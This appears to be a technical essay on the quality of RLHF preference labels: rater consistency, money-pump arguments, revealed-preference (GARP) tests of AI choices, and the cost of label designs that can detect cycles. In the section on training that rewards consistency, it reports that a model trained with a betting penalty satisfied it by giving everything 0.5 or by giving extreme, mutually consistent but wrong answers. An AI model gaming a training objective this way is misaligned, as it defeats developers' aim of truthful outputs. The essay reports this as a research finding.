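Averaging removes some wording effects but not others. Many people gave very different scores to the two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, but these differences nearly canceled out, leaving the averages 1.1 points apart. With the reactor prompts, the averages were 14.9 points apart. If the reactor prompts are equivalent and the wording caused that gap, collecting more ratings of the same prompts won't remove it.

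### Data that would separate the explanations

Developers could test these explanations by building checks into the collection of labels.

| What to collect | Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to each comparison from the same person | Most split about 8 to 2 | Weak but stable preferences |
| Ten answers to each comparison from the same person | Some are unanimous and others split about 5 to 5 | Firm preferences in some cases and none in others |
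| Comparisons with an obvious answer | Frequent mistakes | Inattention |
| Equivalent wordings and reversed orders, assigned at random | Average answers shift in one direction | An effect of the question that averaging won't remove |
| An option to say "I can't judge" | People use it often on certain items | No preference about those items |

The repeats would need to be far enough apart that people don't remember their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. At 50 cents a rating, a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to the $5,000 cost of 10,000 ratings. Twenty repeats per rater would be enough to catch most people who answer at random, but the margin of error would be too large to rank the others reliably.

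Existing datasets rarely allow such tests. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, they typically include the prompt, the replies and the label, but don't reliably identify the rater and usually don't record what the rater had seen before.

Developers also can't detect, by repeating questions, raters who consistently answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could still give the same answer every time the question is repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find such differences.

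Repeated answers can show that someone has changed without showing why. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. A developer should prefer their early answers if they had grown tired, but their later answers if they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone which had happened, and they conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

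## What coherence guarantees for a forecast and for a preference

A rater with stable preferences could still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To justify making her labels consistent, a developer needs a reason to think the change will improve them. Predd and colleagues gave such a reason for forecasts by proving that every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. But their proof relies on outcomes being logically consistent, which may not be true of preferences.

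### Outcomes that obey the same logic

Moving a forecast to the nearest coherent set can't take it further from the truth, because every possible outcome is itself coherent.

Comparisons have the same guarantee if the truth is always a ranking. Suppose people compare the lengths of three bridges in pairs, and 70% say A is longer than B, 70% say B is longer than C, and 70% say C is longer than A. According to *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, shares for up to five options can come from a mix of rankings if and only if, for every three options A, B and C, the shares for A over B, B over C, and C over A add up to between 100% and 200%. Here they add up to 210%, so the nearest consistent set lowers each to about 67%. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores would instead give 50% for each.

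| Truth | Squared error at 70% | At 67% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is longest, then B, then C | 0.670 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| C is longest, then B, then A | 1.070 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 0.270 | 0.333 | 0.750 |

The 67% repair lowers the error for every possible order of the bridges. The last row is a cycle, which bridge lengths can't produce but preferences can. If the rater really has that cycle, the repair moves the shares further from what she prefers. Fitting scores doesn't guarantee a lower error even for bridges, since it raises the error in the first row.

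Most preference labels can't be checked against a true value, as an estimate of a bridge's length can. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, advise treating the labels as "structured assessments rather than absolute truth". The argument for making such labels consistent therefore has to rest on something other than accuracy.

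### The money pump

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they can cost a person money. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a professor can take one of three jobs. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank is worth giving up $500 to him, but he prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 more. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each change of contract.

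| Trade | Why he accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | Much better pay | $20 |
| C for B | Higher rank for slightly less pay | $40 |
| B for A | Higher rank for slightly less pay | $60 |

The professor now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can begin again.

A professor who knew about all three offers could avoid this. He would see that if he accepted B, he would then pay for A and end up with A but $60 poorer. He prefers to have C and be $20 poorer, so he would stop after the first trade.

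The dean can defeat this foresight by changing the order of the offers. He first asks for $20 to end the meeting and leave the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if the professor refuses that too, to swap A for C. Working backward, the professor sees that he would accept C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. His first choice is therefore between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B, and he pays. He could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another scheme that foresight can't stop, which depends on a persistent exploiter.

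The professor might resolve in advance to refuse every offer. Gustafsson replies that the professor would then have to turn down C at the last offer even though he prefers it to A. If the resolution changed his preferences, he would have escaped by giving up his cyclic preferences.

Another objection is that the outcomes may differ in ways the argument ignores. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* lists as one of the argument's assumptions that past trades don't affect what someone wants now. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. This person may find staying home cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. In that case, "staying home" is two different outcomes, and the preferences don't form a cycle. Gustafsson accepts only distinctions that it is rational to care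 about, because if every distinction counted, no set of choices could be inconsistent.

The same thing could happen with raters. A missing safety warning may bother a rater only when the other reply includes one. Her labels would then form a cycle even though she had a good reason for each.

Few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson replies that the argument is about whether preferences are rational, which shouldn't depend on whether someone happens to meet an exploiter. That is a fair reply in philosophy, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether consistent labels will produce better answers. The professor could remove his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences, and his top choice would be A, B or C depending on which he reversed. All three repairs would protect him from the dean equally well, so the argument gives no reason to choose among them.

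The argument is even weaker for majority cycles. In Condorcet's paradox, each rater has a consistent ranking, so no individual would accept all three trades.

### Testing choices without labels

Andrews proposes turning arguments of this kind into tests of an AI system's answers. He uses representation theorems, which state that behavior satisfies certain conditions if and only if some objective could explain it. The objective might be a probability distribution, a utility function that gives every option a value, or both. A developer can check the conditions using the system's answers to invented problems, without knowing any outcomes or collecting human labels.

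De Finetti's theorem applies to probabilities, and the test is to search for a Dutch book. For choices, Andrews uses Sydney Afriat's theorem about how people spend a budget. An example in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) has three unnamed goods, which could be bread, milk and eggs. Here are two of its three shopping trips.

| Trip | Prices of bread, milk and eggs | Amounts bought | Cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
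|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2, $1, $4 | 1, 1, 2 | $11 | $8 |
| Second | $2, $3, $1 | 1, 2, 1 | $9 | $7 |

On each trip the shopper could have bought the other basket for less, so her choices imply that she prefers each basket to the other. This violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which also rules out longer cycles. A trader could make a $5 profit from the $20 she spends. The trader would buy the first basket for $7 at the second trip's prices and sell it to her for $11, then buy the second for $8 at the first trip's prices and sell it to her for $9.

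Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. Andrews measures violations by how much every budget would have to shrink to remove the contradiction. Here it is about 22%, because the second trip's budget would then fall to $7, where the shopper could no longer comfortably afford the first basket.

The third test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a system divides money between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. When the rain ticket costs twice as much, the system buys more rain tickets than dry tickets, which makes sense for a cautious investor only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. When the tickets cost the same, it buys more dry tickets than rain tickets, which implies that dry weather is at least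 as likely as rain, so no single belief explains both choices.

A developer could report the size of these violations or add it to the penalty that training tries to reduce. Andrews would also reword the same problem and count contradictions between the answers. But he stresses that a perfectly consistent system's beliefs and goals "could both be terrible". For example, a shopper who spends every dollar on eggs satisfies GARP. In a budget test that Andrews cites, where a score of 1 means no violations, the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 and did better than people. The test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so it offered little opportunity for contradiction.

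Random answers can also look consistent. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) asked 20 open language models to choose between gambles, then changed a setting to push the models' choice probabilities towards 50%. On average, a model's choices then fit a mix of consistent rankings in 28.1 of 30 conditions, up from 25.2. Song and colleagues attribute the rise to the arithmetic of random choice, since three shares of 50% add up to 1.5, which passes the consistency test.

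### When training rewards consistency

Andrews's paper contains no training experiment, but *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tests a penalty of this kind for probabilities. Dragonevskiy trained a small open model to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee from its answers. The bettor could exploit inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation, or for the same statement in two question formats. In a second experiment, he also added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth he knew.

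| Training | Runs | Guaranteed profit on negations | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Facts and betting penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts only, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts, betting penalty and Brier penalty | 10 | 0.0015 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

The betting penalty alone nearly eliminated the contradictions on negations, but in two of the four runs the model stopped tracking the truth. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this by giving everything a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. The Brier penalty prevented most of these failures, but it requires outcomes, which ordinary preference labels can't supply. A developer who trained a system only to make consistent choices would therefore have no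 similar way to keep it from becoming useless.

### A forecaster trained on consistent shoppers

The best result for consistent choices comes from a different use of Afriat's theorem. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) trained a model to predict what people would choose, rather than to make choices itself. They started with Chronos-2, Amazon's general model for forecasting time series, and created 50,000 artificial shoppers, 40,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. Each shopper had 50 budgets to divide among three goods. For each budget, a program drew random ways of spending all the money until it found one that, together with the shopper's earlier choices, didn't violate GARP.

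They tested the model on 154 people from an earlier experiment on investment choices. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the prices for the next ones, and it predicted how much of each of the three assets the person would buy. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual purchases; lower is better.

| Choices predicted | Random spending of the budget | Chronos-2 without extra training | After training on consistent shoppers |
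|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

Training on artificial shoppers who chose consistently reduced the prediction error by 31% for one choice and by 17% to 18% for longer periods. Over ten choices, it improved predictions for 121 people and made them worse for 33. Only 20 of these 154 people satisfied GARP, so the training helped predict real shoppers even though most of them were inconsistent.

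It isn't clear that consistency caused the improvement. Chronos-2 also learned from the artificial data that shoppers have a fixed budget and that prices limit what they can buy, which its earlier training may not have covered. Aguiar and Kashaev didn't train a comparison model on shoppers who spent their whole budgets but violated GARP. Testing against such a model would show how much of the gain came from consistency and how much from learning about budgets.

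The experiment shows better forecasts, because it used real choices as outcomes, but it doesn't show better choices. If a person wastes money in a predictable way, an accurate model will predict those choices too.

### Raters who are forecasting

Some questions that developers ask raters have outcomes. One of two answers to a mathematics problem may be correct, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't. A rater who judges such questions is forecasting, even if the form asks which reply she "prefers".

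Suppose a rater assigns a probability of 0.8 to program A passing its tests, 0.6 to program B passing, and 0.9 to at least one of them failing. At most two of these outcomes can occur together, so coherent probabilities for them can't add up to more than 2, but hers add up to 2.3. The nearest coherent set is 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. Replacing her probabilities with these lowers her summed squared error by at least 0.03, whatever the test results.

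The other forecasting tools apply too. A developer can give more weight to raters whose probabilities are more coherent, then check whether this improves the Brier score. She can also use raters' past accuracy to estimate how likely their choices are to be right. Suppose two programs are equally likely to be the one that works, and two raters each pick the working program 80% of the time, making their mistakes independently. If both pick the same program, the odds that it works are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. She doesn't need raters for programs she can test quickly. For claims that take an expert hours to check, she could check a sample and use the results to calibrate the raters on the rest.

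Developers often check agreement with human judgments instead. In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues separated objective comparisons from subjective ones. Their combination of people and language models reached 93% agreement on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. For the objective pairs, a developer could often measure accuracy directly by checking the facts or running the code.

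Where there is no such outcome, a developer can create one by asking a rater for the probability that another rater will prefer A. The second rater's choice settles the forecast. If the second rater ranks all the replies, every possible outcome is a ranking, and the guarantee for the bridges applies. If she judges each pair separately, her choices may form a cycle, so the guarantee fails. Either way, these forecasts measure how well a rater knows other raters' tastes, not how well he knows which reply is better.

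### Why separate pairs can't reveal a cycle

Many preference datasets can't show whether raters are consistent. For example, a rater might judge 500 pairs of outputs once each, with each pair answering a different prompt. Scoring every winner 1 and every loser 0 reproduces all 500 labels, whatever the rater chose. The scores would fit just as well if she had flipped a coin each time, or if, shown three replies to the same prompt, she would have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

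Linking the pairs isn't enough. If all 1,000 outputs answered the same prompt, a rater could compare the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. This chain of 999 comparisons connects every output, but some ranking always fits it. A contradiction needs a closed loop, and the number of independent loops is

comparisons − outputs + separate groups

where the comparisons are all of different pairs and a group is a set of outputs that comparisons connect. Separate pairs give 500 − 1,000 + 500 = 0, and the chain gives 999 − 1,000 + 1 = 0.

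Missing comparisons can also hide a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a dataset that compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry scores predict that 80% of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do. The developer couldn't detect this error from the dataset, because the scores fit both observed comparisons exactly.

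### What redundancy costs for 1,000 outputs

To detect contradictions, a developer has to collect labels that would be redundant if raters were consistent. The costs below assume 50 cents per judgment, and the groups of three use 999 outputs.

| Design | Judgments | Cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 separate pairs, judged once | 500 | $250 | No contradictions |
| 500 separate pairs, judged twice | 1,000 | $500 | Changed answers, but no cycles |
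| 333 groups of three, every pair judged once | 999 | $500 | Cycles in 333 triples |
| 250 groups of four, every pair judged once | 1,500 | $750 | Cycles in 1,000 overlapping triples |
| 200 groups of five, every pair judged 15 times | 30,000 | $15,000 | Some stable cycles, as distinct from noise |

Larger groups also cover fewer prompts, so a reward model would train on less varied data. Testing one person's consistency requires the same rater to judge every pair in a group, preferably at different times. If different raters judge the pairs, a cycle may come from disagreement between them.

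Checking a triple for cycles catches only one of the three possible single mistakes. Suppose a rater's true ranking is A, B, C. If she mislabels A and B, her labels fit the ranking B, A, C, and if she mislabels B and C, they fit A, C, B. Only a mistake about A and C produces a cycle, and that is probably the easiest comparison to get right. In groups of four, three of the six possible single mistakes produce a cycle. Overlapping triples can also help locate the mistake. If a rater mislabels the comparison between the best and worst of four replies, two triples become cyclic, and the only comparison they share is the wrong one. Judging each pair twice catches any mistake that the rater doesn't repeat.

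A developer can save some money by deciding whether to collect the third comparison in a triple after seeing the first two. Jahan and colleagues point out that if B beats both A and C, or loses to both, no result between A and C can complete a cycle. With consistent raters and a randomly chosen B, only a third of triples would need the third comparison to test for a cycle.

Counting cycles doesn't show whether they are stable. Raters who choose at random produce cycles in 25% of triples. Raters who fit the Bradley-Terry model, with neighboring replies scored one point apart, produce them in about 13%, or 42 of the 333 triples. If raters preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A 70% of the time each, a cycle would appear in 37% of attempts. A developer who finds 42 cycles therefore has no reason yet to stop giving each reply a single score.

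Repeating the comparisons can separate noise from stable cycles, but it takes many answers. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used five items per category and asked each person to choose 15 times between each of the ten pairs, or 150 choices per category. If someone prefers one reply 70% of the time, 15 answers estimate that share with a margin of error of about 23 percentage points. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A 70% of the time each, the three shares add up to 2.1, just above the limit of 2 for someone who switches between consistent rankings. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 250 answers per pair. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by reading choice probabilities directly from language models.

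The answer also depends on what counts as a consistent preference. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reclassified that study's participants using two standard definitions. One allows a person to switch between consistent rankings, while the other requires the person's more frequent choices to form a ranking. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A 60% of the time each meets the first definition, because the shares add up to 1.8 and the limit is 2, but not the second.

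Graded labels give more information per judgment, though each judgment may take longer. If a rater says A beats B by two steps and B beats C by one, A should beat C by three. If the rater says one step instead, the grades are inconsistent even though the preferences form no cycle. The scale has to allow three steps in each direction for this example, and a five-point scale with a tie in the middle allows only two. Grades also show how much a choice matters. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a case in which the option with the highest total value is never the best for any single query, and ranks lower when the labels record only order. Grades can't reveal a contradiction among 500 pairs that share no options, because some set of scores will match any strengths the rater gives.

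Probabilistic labels can reveal contradictions even when a rater compares only two outputs. She could give the probability that another rater will prefer A and, later, the probability that this other rater will prefer B. If the form doesn't allow ties, the two should add up to 1. Asking both questions about all 500 pairs would cost $500. These labels also distinguish a choice she expects 55% of people to share from one she expects 95% to share, while ordinary labels record both identically. But people's probabilities tend to lean towards 0.5, so the developer would need to compare some of them with other raters' actual choices.

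A developer could limit redundancy to part of the data by putting 100 of the 1,000 outputs into 25 groups of four and leaving the other 900 in separate pairs. This would take 600 judgments and cost $300, $50 more than the cheapest design. She could then check 100 overlapping triples for cycles, enough for a rough estimate of how common cycles are.
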